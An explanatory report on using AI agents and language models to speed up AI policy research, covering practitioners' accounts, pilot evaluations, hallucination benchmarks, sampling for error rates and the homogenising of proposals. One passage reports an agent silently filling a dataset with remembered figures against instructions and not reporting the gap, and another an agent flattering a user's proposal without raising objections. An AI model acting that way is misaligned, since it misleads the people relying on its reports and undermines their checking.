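# Using AI systems to speed up AI policy research and analysis

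## Who advises policy researchers to use AI, and what do they propose?

AI policy research is the study of how governments, companies and international bodies should develop, use and regulate artificial intelligence. Researchers work in think tanks, universities, legislatures, civil services and AI companies. They mostly write reviews of existing research, comparisons of bills and memos for officials, and they sometimes draft language for a statute. Some also assemble data. Helen Toner, interim executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, said in a 2025 ChinaTalk interview (*Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*) that its staff publish research and then seek out policymakers, brief them and work with their teams on legislation.

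Some people now urge AI policy researchers to hand part of their work to AI systems, mainly to save time. A memo is of little use if it arrives after the vote, and the facts about AI can change while it is being drafted. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave an example in issue 478 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, in autumn 2026. ProgramBench tests whether AI systems can rebuild software from the finished program and its documentation. Every system scored zero when the test came out in May 2026, but by autumn one was fully solving 18.5% of the tasks. An analyst who wrote in May that no system could do this would have had to correct the memo within months.

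Staff shortages add to the pressure, and not only in AI policy. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an essay on American regulation in general, describes officials who must write long, dense rules and the preambles that justify them. It predicts that the next administration will have a lot of work and fewer people to do it, and argues that even current models could help.

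Four terms recur in this debate. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on a very large body of text that can answer questions, summarise and write in ordinary language; Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are the best-known examples. An agent is an LLM with tools, such as web search and file access, that works through a task in many steps without a person prompting each one. Clark gave much the same definition to the journalist Ezra Klein in *How Fast Will A.I. Agents Rip Through the Economy?*. To compare two bills in a chatbot, a user pastes in the text and asks questions, whereas an agent can find, download and read both bills and return a table. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, also writes and runs programs, so it can collect figures from several hundred documents and chart them. Hallucination, a constant risk with all of these systems, is the presentation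 of a false statement, figure or citation as fact.

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 social scientists from February and March 2026, in which 81% had tried chatbots in their research and 20% had adopted coding agents. The figures may differ for policy researchers. This gap explains why the keenest advocates say little about chatbots and want people to delegate work to agents.

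### Jack Clark's example

Clark was a Bloomberg reporter before he moved into AI, and he has written his newsletter, *Import AI*, a digest of new research papers, for about ten years. He opened issue 441, in January 2026, with an essay called "My agents are working. Are yours?" He writes that he sat in a coffee shop before a dawn hike and set several research agents to work. While he walked, they read thousands of papers, compiled data and cross-checked it. By the time he had a phone signal again, they had produced three reports. One tracked test scores and trends on the way to machine intelligence, another charted the price of solar panels over time, and the third analysed the forces for and against putting seatbelts in cars. The seatbelt report is the closest to ordinary policy work because it covers the history of a safety rule and the people who fought it.

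Clark estimated that each report would have taken him "perhaps a week of sustained work". He summarises papers every week, so his guess is better informed than most people's would be, but nobody wrote the same reports by hand for comparison. The essay also doesn't say how many errors the reports contained or how many hours a careful reader would need to check them. Clark further claims that the agents held more papers in mind than he could and produced insights he might have struggled to reach, but he offers no comparison to support these claims either.

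In the same essay, Clark describes a smaller job. For several years he had wanted a way to search his own archive, but each time he tried to build one with Claude he hit some obstacle and gave up. This time he gave the job to Claude Cowork, an agent product from Anthropic. In under an hour, it mapped and copied his website, installed the software, converted the text into embeddings (lists of numbers that place passages with similar meanings close together), and built a search tool with a window he could type into. This claim is easier to believe because he was reporting how long a finished job took, and a fault in a search tool tends to be easier to notice than an error in a report on seatbelts.

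By May he had gone further, as he described in a lecture at Oxford, reprinted in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026). While preparing an essay on AI systems that do AI research, he asked an AI system to find every item on the subject in the newsletter archive, with references. He then asked it to read the papers behind those items, extract the data and draw graphs. He saved the procedure as a "skill", a set of instructions the system can run again on request, and asked for twenty more graphs. The system read a few hundred papers to produce them. Some of the graphs drew on papers and tests he had never come across, so he read those. He has since used the same skill to explore biology, a field he knows less well, choosing the graphs that interest him and reading the papers behind them.

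Clark said AI did weeks of work in minutes, though this is again his own estimate. He says the slow part of making a graph is reading the caveats in each paper and working out which measurements are meaningful and which are worthless, work that isn't visible in the finished graph. He has a decade of practice at spotting bad measurements in AI research, and he says the skill works only because he had that hobby to build on. In biology he has to rely on the underlying papers, which is presumably why he reads them. A junior analyst who copies his method will work faster immediately but will need some years to develop the same judgement.

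### Hiring and checking at Anthropic

Clark uses AI the same way at work as he does at home. In the Oxford lecture, he said that Claude now drafts many of the documents Anthropic's staff use to reason about strategy, and that colleagues are still working out how to show how much of a document Claude wrote and how much of it they endorse. Think tanks that let a model write first drafts will face the same problem, but their readers are outside the organization.

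In June 2026, Clark and Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, were guests on the Bloomberg podcast Odd Lots, in the episode *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. Clark was setting up a team called Rule of Law and AI. In The Transcript Desk's transcript, he says he first planned to recruit engineers and add lawyers and legal scholars afterwards. He dropped the engineers from the plan because Claude does the engineering well enough for the lawyers to manage alone. For a small policy institute, this may be the most consequential thing he has said, because data work has long required a programmer on the payroll and many institutes cannot afford one.

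The evidence for it is thin so far. A hiring decision shows only what a manager believes, and the team is too new for anyone to judge its output. Anthropic's analysis of how people use Claude Code gives the idea some support. Sessions succeeded more often when the user knew the subject matter well, although the gap between intermediate and expert users was modest. That fits a team of lawyers who know law and leave the code to Claude. But Anthropic was studying its own product, and success in a coding session is not the same as producing a sound legal argument.

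On the podcast, Clark paired the hiring story with a warning that as AI systems do more of the work, people need the habit of reading transcripts and the competence to spot-check them. A transcript is the full record of what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. Clark mentioned a colleague's staff retreat talk titled "I have locked the doors and we are reading transcripts". He was responding to McCrory, who had just described a dataset that Claude filled with numbers from memory without saying so. Clark also remarked that agents drift into formulaic research when no researcher sets their direction. Overall, he advised researchers to delegate the labour but choose the questions and check the work themselves. Neither Clark nor McCrory said how many hours the checking takes, and the net time saved depends on that.

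Clark advises policy researchers mainly by example rather than by instruction. He also nudges them in the title of the January essay and, more broadly, in the Oxford lecture, where he told his audience to "explore the future, or retreat from the present". At the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok in October 2026, he urged an audience of economists, bankers and officials to build laboratories and electricity supply, remove obstacles to putting discoveries to use, and show restraint in developing AI, but he did not discuss how their own analysts should work.

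### How much of the work to hand over

Nick Scott, a trainer at a 2026 school for think tank staff in Barcelona, told participants that their organisations were using AI for tiny improvements to existing routines, such as drafting a LinkedIn post, when they could hand over whole tasks. His example, reported in the Center for Global Development's *The “Triple Threat” Facing Think Tanks*, was writing fifty versions of a policy brief for fifty audiences. The school served think tanks of every kind, and the example is not specific to AI policy.

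No think tank could pay staff to write fifty versions of a brief, so the model would be doing new work rather than replacing anyone. But a claim can change each time the brief is rewritten, so an institute that puts its name on all fifty versions has to read them all. The same blog post argues that a think tank's advantage lies in trusted, well-grounded work and that producing more content won't provide it, which is somewhat at odds with producing fifty briefs. The post also recommends written policies on which tools staff may use and how. Another trainer, David Watson, listed the tasks he thought people should keep: judging what is politically feasible, building trust, gathering original data, and deciding what deserves attention.

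The Institute for Government, a London think tank, makes a similar distinction for civil servants. It argues that LLMs are already changing parts of policy making, including how officials turn findings into a first draft of advice to a minister, but that steering a proposal through Whitehall's competing interests is largely unchanged for now.

Toner's proposal is the most demanding. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk and has since tried out AI-built advocacy websites himself, told her he could now code in two hours a data visualisation he once thought needed a team and budget like CSET's. She replied that CSET was asking what a larger team can do that one person with the same tools still cannot. Her main example was entity resolution, which involves working out that "Google London" and "DeepMind" both belong under Google in a huge body of text. CSET put language models into a pipeline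 that its staff had designed and validated, and Toner said the results were far better than earlier ones. The team also used models to parse about 3,000 Chinese military contracts to buy AI, and compared models along the way to learn when a job needs an expensive one and when a lighter, faster one is enough.

Toner gave no accuracy figures in the interview, so "far past" is her own judgement. Her method still distinguishes her from Clark. A solo analyst can run a model over 3,000 contracts in an afternoon, but checking a sample by hand, measuring the error rate and trying a second model takes staff. She also doubted that AI would take over whole jobs soon. She called it "jagged", a term she credits to the business scholar Ethan Mollick, meaning that it is very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others. One reason is that much of what a worker knows about an organisation is never written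 down where a model could read it. Agents have improved a great deal since she said this in 2025, but the point about unwritten context holds up better than most, because it concerns what people tell the model and would apply even to a very capable one.

CSET's contracts also illustrate an argument for using these tools to make research more rigorous rather than faster. Research on security and foreign policy has few enforceable standards of rigour. Testing a claim against every relevant case takes more reading than an analyst can do, so analysts pick a few cases and readers have to trust the choice. Peer review is slow and misses errors. If a model can sort thousands of documents by a written rule, another team can rerun the rule and look for mistakes. A model can also draft the first round of objections to an argument before any colleague sees it. Researchers can test whether models do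 either task reliably.

Another group thinks written reports were never the right product. Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress and Max Bodach of the Foundation for American Innovation, two younger Washington think tanks, joined Schneider in April 2026 for an episode on what think tanks like theirs do differently. Schneider (2026), in *The Think Tank New Breed (IFP + FAI)*, described part of the discussion as being about whether AI eats the think tank "or just the parts that weren't working anyway". The rest of the description suggests those parts might include white papers, which it ranks below a think tank's effect on policy. It also says that whoever writes a brief should be the one to pitch it to Congress. If that is right, AI drafting threatens institutes that rely on publishing papers much more than those that rely on persuading people.

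### What the advocates stand to gain

Clark has a financial interest in this advice. He co-founded Anthropic, which sells Claude and makes the tools in his stories, and it earns more revenue when more customers delegate whole projects to agents. The software developer Simon Willison tends to ignore forward-looking hype from AI companies because they are raising money and trying to influence American policy, but he makes a partial exception for Clark. He wrote in *5 Questions for Jack Clark* that Clark's newsletter leads him to take Clark more seriously than many other sources. That is a fair reason to believe Clark's account of what he did, but a weaker reason to accept his estimate of how much time it saved.

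A second conflict is specific to AI policy research, because Anthropic is a party to the disputes that researchers study. It publishes policy priorities that call for binding rules from governments. At the time of the podcast, the company was in daily talks with the US government, which, according to Odd Lots, had just forced it to block foreign access to its two leading models. Clark (2022) wrote that a surprisingly large share of policy work at big technology companies consists of getting governments to look in one direction and away from another. He now calls himself both a narrator of AI's progress and one of the people causing it, and says he tries to be open about that. None of this shows that Claude slants a comparison of two AI bills, but it gives an analyst reason to run the same comparison on a competitor's model, bearing in mind that the competitor also has a stake in the bills.

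The other advocates have less at stake. Toner once sat on OpenAI's board, but her more relevant interest is that she was running a large data team while arguing that such teams still matter. Scott has trained think tanks at least once and may do so for a living, and the blog post that reports his advice recommends a budget for training staff in AI. These are ordinary professional interests, but they mean that nearly everyone offering the advice has a reason to like it, so somebody else needs to measure the time savings and accuracy they describe.

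## How well do AI tools find, read and summarise policy material?

Several groups have tried AI tools on policy work, but most asked users for opinions and few counted hours or errors. The results also go out of date quickly. In 2023, Haman and Školník asked ChatGPT for a literature review and found that two-thirds of the papers it listed did not exist. Citations to nonexistent papers have since appeared in published reports. Haman and Školník advised against using ChatGPT for research at all. Two years later, they repeated the exercise with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which searches the web as an agent. It listed real and influential papers, and they now strongly recommend it.

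### Literature reviews

Avis, Ball and colleagues (2026) recount that reversal in *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools*, then report their own pilot. It ran from October 2024 to April 2025 in a research service that answers questions from the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. The service covers development and diplomacy, not AI policy, but its work resembles a think tank's. An official sends a question, often on an obscure or contested topic, and a researcher summarises the evidence within a month or two.

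Ten researchers used three AI tools on nineteen of these products. Fifteen of the nineteen were rapid evidence assessments, which are literature reviews done in days or weeks for a policy decision, with fewer steps than a full systematic review. Each assessment gets six days of desk research. Avis and colleagues don't name the tools, but describe them as a chat tool built on models such as GPT-4, a research assistant that searches academic databases and extracts data from papers, and systematic review software that uses text mining to pick out relevant studies. The researchers could use the tools at any stage, from narrowing the question to searching, screening and checking, and then filled in a form about how it went. They were not allowed to upload documents or have AI write the text.

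The tools helped most at the start, when a researcher was getting to know a subject. The team rated them ideal for four of the nineteen questions, tolerable for one, superficial for eleven and no use for three. Of the comments on speed, 44% were positive and 6% negative, with the rest mixed. Comments on quality were 22% positive and 28% negative. Nobody timed the work or counted mistakes, so the pilot can't show how many of the six days a tool saves.

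The pilot's rules probably made the tools perform worse. One researcher noted that the research assistant tool did better with full papers, but the team had banned uploads for legal and confidentiality reasons, which must often have left the tool without them. Agents in late 2026 can also do far more of the work than a GPT-4 chat tool could. But a newer model won't necessarily fix the bias in the sources. The research assistant tool favoured well-cited papers, typically by academics in the Global North, and the chat tool drew only on publicly available material.

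The UK Department for Business and Trade (DBT) built its own tool for the early stages of a rapid evidence assessment, described in its paper *Transforming Rapid Evidence Assessments with Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The user types in a research question and can set a date range or ask for open-access papers only. An LLM suggests themes and a structure for the review. The app then searches large research databases such as OpenAlex and removes duplicates and any paper without a title or abstract. It returns a table of the papers most worth reading, with links, but the user still has to read them.

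In August 2025 a few of the department's analysts were testing this prototype. One said it provided "a solid evidence base within minutes", but DBT published no timings or error rates and didn't name the model. DBT could get an error rate without much work by running the app on questions its staff had already reviewed by hand and counting how many of the papers used in those reviews appear in the table. AI policy would be a hard case because much of the literature consists of think tank reports, government papers and company documents, which often have no abstract, so the filter could discard them.

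### Bills

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), released in January 2026, explains how the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University analysed 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. None of the steps it describes used an LLM. The team wanted to choose a tool for each job instead of defaulting to the latest generative model.

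They began with a public database of bills and kept those that contained enough terms from a list, such as "facial recognition" and "deep fake". The list left out "AI" on its own, partly because "ai" is a word in Hawaiian. They excluded budget bills and bills from Puerto Rico, which are mostly in Spanish, and shortened 245 very long bills to the passages around the keywords. These choices affect every count that follows.

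The researchers then used topic modelling, a statistical method that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together. The software identifies topics without being given a list of subjects. For example, it finds that "candidate", "synthetic" and "election" often appear in the same bills, treats them as a topic, and estimates how likely each bill is to belong to it. The software produced twelve topics, which the researchers merged by hand into seven groups. The two largest were synthetic content and generative AI, with 542 bills, and AI task forces, with 531. A bill could belong to more than one group.

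Some placements look odd. The health group's examples include a Virginia bill on abortion and another on clergy visiting patients. The education group includes a Texas resolution congratulating a high school team on winning an agricultural contest. The software gave each at least a 70% probability of belonging to its topic. They presumably mention AI somewhere, since the keyword search found them, but few analysts would call them AI bills. Pham and colleagues give no error rate for the groups, so a reader can't tell how many of the 189 health bills are like this.

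The team traced copying by comparing the 1,804 bills with three model bills, which are templates for legislators to adapt. A program scored how closely each sentence of ten words or more matched sentences in the other text, based on the insertions and deletions needed to turn one into the other. The team called a bill highly similar to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences scored 80% or more against it. By this measure, twelve bills were highly similar to a template from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law.

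Journalists at The Record had already found six state bills similar to another template, which the human resources company Workday reportedly promoted. The program missed one of the six, Connecticut's SB 2, but found an Oklahoma bill that wasn't on the journalists' list. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), which summarises the work for a wider audience, mentions the Oklahoma bill but not the Connecticut miss. Comparing wording tends to miss bills that borrow an idea and rewrite it. An LLM might catch them, but its answer can change from one run to the next, while the sentence score stays the same. Neither method shows who copied whom, and some of the 2023 bills may have influenced the Workday template.

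The last method analyses a single bill, where the definitions of key terms often refer to one another. The team drew these definitions as a directed graph, in which each term is a point and an arrow runs from one term to another if the first term's definition mentions the second. If the arrows form a loop, the definitions are circular. In the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, the definition of "process" mentions "personal data", whose definition mentions "de-identified data", whose definition relies on "process". Deleting the mention of personal data from the definition of "process" would break the loop.

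That loop is a drafting slip, but others matter a great deal. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a "consumer report" comes from a "consumer reporting agency", and an agency is a business that supplies consumer reports. Data brokers have used this circularity to argue that some of the law's requirements don't apply to them. A program can find the loop, but a lawyer has to judge whether anyone could exploit it. The graph also shows which terms would affect the most other definitions if their wording changed. For example, the American Privacy Rights Act defines 60 terms, including "individual", which appears in 36 of the other definitions.

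A coding agent could now write programs like these for an analyst who can't code. The LLM would write the rule and an ordinary program would apply it, which makes the result easier to inspect than if the LLM assessed every bill itself.

Vanderbilt Law School's *How Can AI Accelerate Governance Research?* announces tools that come closer to the second approach, along with a guide to building custom LLMs for governance research. In its example, a trade association analyst who advises companies operating in several states uses the AI Governance Bills Tracker to search for a compliance requirement, find the relevant bills and compare their definitions without reading hundreds of pages. The announcement gives no accuracy figures, which this analyst needs more than the ACLU does, because a missing bill could leave a company breaking the law but would hardly change a national count.

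### Public opinion

In *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a workflow for studying public opinion in collections of text too large for anyone to read. The researcher picks a source, such as a set of Reddit forums, and an LLM pulls out relevant quotes. The researcher sets broad themes, and the LLM sorts the quotes among them, proposes narrower themes within each and assigns every quote to one of these. The software then counts the quotes and produces a report with examples.

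Eleven experienced policy researchers tried a version built on GPT-4. They spent 10 to 15 minutes on one topic with the tool and the same time on another with their usual methods and no AI. The topics were climate change and children's use of social media. They found about two more themes with the tool, and seven of the eleven rated its speed positively. According to a caption in the paper, this suggests the process is an order of magnitude faster, but two extra themes don't support that claim. One participant estimated that gathering public opinion takes up about 10% of policy research, so a tool that did it instantly would shorten the whole process by about a tenth. Participants gave data quality the lowest ratings, and several wanted to know who had written the posts.

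The second study was about an AI policy topic, how Americans see AI's effect on the economy. Liu and colleagues ran the workflow on nearly 5.5 million Reddit entries from 288 forums and on 1,058 interviews that a GPT-4o chatbot held with US adults in August 2025. For comparison, two researchers read six reports from organisations such as Gallup and Pew and listed 22 themes by hand. The workflow found 16 of these themes in the Reddit entries and 16 in the interviews, for a total of 18 across both. It also found ideas on Reddit that the reports lacked, such as universal basic income. It didn't find mental health at work or the fairness of AI hiring tools in the interviews, because the chatbot's guide had no questions about them.

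That is a good result for a first look at a subject, but the counts behind the themes are less reliable. The LLM extracted 122,191 Reddit quotes as relevant, but the next step labelled 27% of them off-topic. Only 1.3% were about what the government should do, which is what a policy researcher most needs. In the interviews, where the chatbot asked about this directly, the figure was 26%. The team checked three quotes under each theme to make sure the LLM hadn't invented them. They didn't measure how often the LLM put real quotes under the wrong theme, because they relied on earlier work that had validated the method.

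### Missing sources and invented numbers

Liu and colleagues gave the model the text to work from, but a model can do much worse when it has to find its own sources. In early 2026, a ChinaTalk writer tested Claude Code as a China analyst (the article doesn't say which model it was running). The writer asked why Ma Xingrui, a member of China's Politburo, had been missing important meetings. Claude ran two web searches and relied mostly on the first page of results. Its top two sources were both from Vision Times, a newspaper affiliated with the Falun Gong religious movement, and it relied on them for a theory linking Ma to a purge of the military. It also called him a native of Shandong, though he was born in Heilongjiang.

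The writer blamed much of this on paywalls, which kept Claude from reading better reporting. A reader added that many news sites also tell AI crawlers to stay out, and that Claude complies. Paywalls may also limit AI policy research, since much of the best reporting on AI companies and export controls is behind them. In another test, the writer gave Claude a blog post about China's refusal to let in Nvidia's H200 chips, and Claude wrongly doubted that the refusal had happened.

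Claude did much better with social media. The writer connected it to Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, in under half an hour, and it collected about 60 posts and 1,500 comments on President Trump's threats to take over Greenland. It interpreted the slang correctly, and after reading some of the posts the writer largely agreed with its findings. But its first analysis covered only the comments on the most-liked post. Someone who wasn't checking its work might have published the views of one comment section as those of the whole sample.

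On Odd Lots, Anthropic's Peter McCrory described asking Claude to build a dataset for comparing American states before and after the pandemic, according to The Transcript Desk. He asked it to download figures from the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and other sources, but it couldn't get anything from before 2019. Instead of reporting the problem, it filled the gap with numbers from its training data, although he had told it several times not to type in figures itself. He said someone without an economist's sense of what looks wrong might not have caught it. His team now tests whether job applicants notice this kind of decision. One precaution is to make the agent save every file it downloads and label each number with its source file, so that an analyst can spot figures that have no source.

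*AA-Omniscience*, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures how prone models are to answering when they don't know. It uses factual questions that a model has to answer from memory. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right, including those it answered only in part or declined to answer. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59% at maximum effort (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). In late October, the rates were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

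The 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, not among all questions. A model that gets 60 questions in 100 right and has a rate of 59% will give about 24 wrong answers. A model can also get a low rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer correctly, even if it can answer very few. The lowest rate on the firm's chart, 1%, belongs to a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. The test is more relevant to cases like McCrory's, where the document is missing and the model can either report that or guess. It doesn't show how often a model will misreport a document it has been given.

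### Checking a sample

An analyst who wants the error rate for a particular job can measure it. Suppose a model sorts 1,800 bills by subject. The analyst draws 100 at random, reads them and finds 5 in the wrong category. The best estimate is that 5% of all the bills are wrong, or 90. But another 100 bills might have contained 3 errors or 8, so the analyst needs a range. The usual calculation, at 95% confidence, gives an error rate between about 2% and 11%, or roughly 40 to 200 bills. (If many analysts drew samples and worked out ranges this way, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate.)

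The analyst can publish that range and make claims that would still be true if there were 200 errors. A category of 540 bills would still be larger than one of 100 even if every error had moved a bill from the second to the first. But if two categories had 542 and 531 bills, like the two largest groups in the ACLU's count, the analyst couldn't say which was really larger, because even 40 errors could reverse the order.

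Claims about rare bills need a separate check. If only ten of the 1,800 would require a licence to train large models, a sample of 100 will probably contain one of them or none, so it can't show whether the model found the rest. The analyst would have to search for those bills by keyword and read each one. The sample also excludes bills that the first search rejected, so the analyst should draw a second sample from those.

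A larger sample narrows the range, but slowly. If the analyst read 400 bills instead of 100 and found 20 errors, the range would be about 3% to 8%, roughly half as wide. At ten minutes a bill, reading even 100 takes about two working days, which the analyst should subtract from the time the model saved.

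## What happens when AI drafts the proposal or does the analysis?

In 2026, Jordan Schneider asked Claude Code to turn an idea into a finished policy proposal, and described the result on ChinaTalk. A Senate staffer had wanted ways to protect the American biotech industry from Chinese competition. Schneider, who doesn't specialise in biotech, suggested that 10% of the revenue from Chinese drugs licensed into the US should fund research in America. He told Claude to look for legislative and regulatory ways to do this, build a website pitching the idea and write some legal text.

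Ten minutes later he had all of it. He found the site "completely plausible" and thought its arguments were better than those on most lobbyists' pages. He felt that for about $5 he had come up with a better idea than the congressional commission on biotechnology had.

Then he sent the site to some friends. Arnab Datta, who works at a think tank, replied that raising drug prices looked like a political loser. Schneider said it was like a tariff, and Datta said that was his point. Kevin, who works in corporate development at a biotech company, said companies would factor the levy into future deals, which would give European companies an advantage in licensing Chinese drugs. Suppose an American and a European company each think a drug is worth $100 million. If the American company expects to lose $10 million to the levy, it can bid only $90 million, so the European company gets the drug.

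Schneider asked Claude to improve on the flat rate, and it built a more elaborate scheme. He suspected Claude was flattering him, so he asked for a page arguing against the idea. The first objections, that the levy broke World Trade Organization rules and would cost Americans access to breakthrough drugs, didn't move him, but later ones did, and he was embarrassed enough to continue the conversation off the website. When he asked Claude whether the idea was any good, it gave him a B+, which he thought was fair.

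Claude could find serious objections, but it didn't raise them while building the pitch. An analyst could ask for them before drafting starts. Schneider's prompt also put the levy on revenue, but he describes it as a levy on profits and doesn't mention the discrepancy. For a drug with $1 billion in sales and $200 million in profit, the levy would be $100 million on revenue but $20 million on profit. Someone writing the clause by hand would have had to choose between revenue and profits.

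Schneider concluded that as policy research gets cheaper, think tank staff will be valued more for their taste and their ability to persuade people in person. His friends' replies support this. Datta and Kevin didn't need a long report to see the problem, because Datta knew what politicians would avoid and Kevin knew how companies negotiate.

### What expert readers think of AI drafts

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, a 2026 set of guidelines, rates drafting as perhaps the policymaking task LLMs do best. Few researchers have tested that on expert readers. In *The End of the Policy Analyst?*, Safaei and Longo (2024) compared briefing notes written by a language model, by people, and by a model with human editing. Two panels of retired senior public servants graded the notes, and only one panel knew that AI was involved. The model's unedited notes weren't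 useful, but the panels' comments suggested that such notes could supplement an analyst's work.

The paper came out in March 2024, but the model was already old. Safaei's thesis of the same title lists GPT-2, released in 2019, among its keywords. The result is therefore almost no evidence about current models. The design is still good, and someone could cheaply repeat the study with a new model.

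George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* summarises a later test in which Richard Beutel and Art Nicewick used ChatGPT and Grok to analyse the FoRGED Act and suggest improvements to it. The bill would overhaul how the US Defense Department buys equipment. An expert panel that included members of the Senate Armed Services Committee reviewed the work. It found the summaries and historical comparisons helpful, but found the drafts less persuasive than a human drafter's and weaker on what different political actors would want. The models also couldn't always explain the gaps in their knowledge.

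Readers who aren't judging a draft for a minister may be easier to satisfy. Between October 2023 and March 2024, Keenan, Koo and colleagues (*Man vs. Machine*, 2024) showed 366 people in eleven countries a blog post about a food policy paper. Either a researcher or GPT-4 had written the post, and the team varied what it told readers about the author. The AI posts used simpler language but got lower ratings, except when readers were told that AI had written the post and researchers had checked it. Readers' stated plans to use the research didn't differ between the groups. GPT-4 was summarising a finished paper, so the experiment didn't test whether it could work out what a government should do.

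### Do proposals become more alike?

The George Mason panel also worried about "path dependency". AI is good at refining what already exists, so staff who rely on it might come to favour small changes over bold reforms. The panel didn't measure this, and a small study offers some evidence against it. *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025) compares recommendations by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o with those human researchers made in ten papers on Chinese social security. It credits the models with designing broad reforms that connect health care, finance and civil affairs, but warns that such plans can be sound in theory but ignore the institutions that would have to carry them out.

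Schneider ran into something like the panel's worry. He asked Claude for a proposal to ban Chinese electric cars from crossing the border from Canada and Mexico, and its first proposal concentrated on the Chinese carmaker BYD's factories in Mexico. He called this angle less gimmicky, but it wasn't what he had asked for, and he had to steer Claude back.

A related problem is homogenisation, where work by different people grows more alike because they use the same models. An LLM writes by choosing words that are likely to come next, so it usually gives a common answer. Analysts at different institutes who ask the same few models similar questions will tend to get similar drafts, and their agents will search the same freely accessible pages. Suppose a model recommends licensing AI developers in 80% of its answers. If five institutes each ask it once, the chance that all five get that recommendation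 is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If each institute had a 30% chance of recommending licensing without the model, the chance that all five would do so is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Each draft might be sensible, and no single institute would notice anything wrong.

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes how homogenization could reinforce itself as people get used to the standard output and imitate it, and developers train new models on text from older ones.

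Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of how much the models' own arguments overlap, in *Argument Collapse*. They had five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, answer the questions that human writers had answered in 195 debates from a New York Times series. They counted a main argument as unique if no other member of the same group (human writers or models) made substantially the same one in that debate. Among the human writers, 65.3% of main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% among the models. In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models but only two of the nine human writers argued for keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of sterility.

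The gap is probably smaller among policy analysts. Newspaper editors invited those writers, presumably because they would disagree, whereas analysts at one institute often have similar training and views. Kim and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to research writing.

Asking for variety helped only partly. A typical model still found about half of the distinct human arguments, and all five models combined found 74%. Together, they found 98% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 68% of those that one person had made. Supplying the main argument didn't solve the problem either. When the team gave a model different writers' arguments, backgrounds and tones, 18% of its supporting points were unique, compared with 41% for people who shared a main argument. An analyst who chooses a position and asks Claude to defend it may therefore get much the same reasons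 as everyone else who does so.

That study compared models, not people using them. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o mini. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. But participants chose how much to use the model, and those without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write.

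Their other experiment avoids that problem and is closer to AI policy. In 2021, 86 students wrote opinion pieces about self-driving cars and revised them after expert feedback. The researchers later gave the first drafts and the feedback to three small models. The students' revisions changed the meaning in various directions, but the models' revisions all moved it in the same direction, even when the instruction was only to fix the grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku removed the "perhaps" and added that the country wouldn't be ready until it could introduce them efficiently. In a policy memo, that would be a different recommendation. An analyst who read the tracked changes would notice it.

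*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises earlier controlled experiments, which also found that people's essays, stories and ideas became more alike when they used AI. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) describes the same pattern in ideas for new products. None of these experiments studied working policy analysts, so the size of the effect on their proposals is unknown.

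Agents can converge too. Clark warned on Odd Lots about formulaic research, citing nine Claude agents that a safety researcher hadn't given different areas to explore, according to The Transcript Desk. His description matches an April 2026 Anthropic experiment. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. They gave each agent in one team its own starting direction and let another team choose.

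Claude sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families, and the researchers measured variety with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of agents working on each family. For nine agents, entropy is about 3.2 bits if each works on a different family and zero if they all work on the same one. The undirected team soon concentrated on a few families, while the directed team kept its variety, improved faster and finished with a better result.

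AI agents can converge on one method and still make progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), most of ten automated research projects settled on one method partway through, and about a fifth of the final score came after that. But those agents could use a score to check whether a method was working. A question such as how to regulate AI companions has no such score, so an analyst can't easily tell whether the agents have settled on the best answer or just the most familiar one. Giving each agent a different approach at the start takes very little effort.

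### Invented references and convenient results

On 10 April 2026, South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy for public comment. The government withdrew it 16 days later, after it emerged that at least 10% of the academic references were fictitious, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). IT-Online reported that the minister, Solly Malatsi, said the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included without proper verification. According to African News Agency, the cabinet had approved the draft before publication, so several people who could have checked the references evidently didn't. This is an example of overreliance, which means accepting a model's output without the checking or thinking the task needs.

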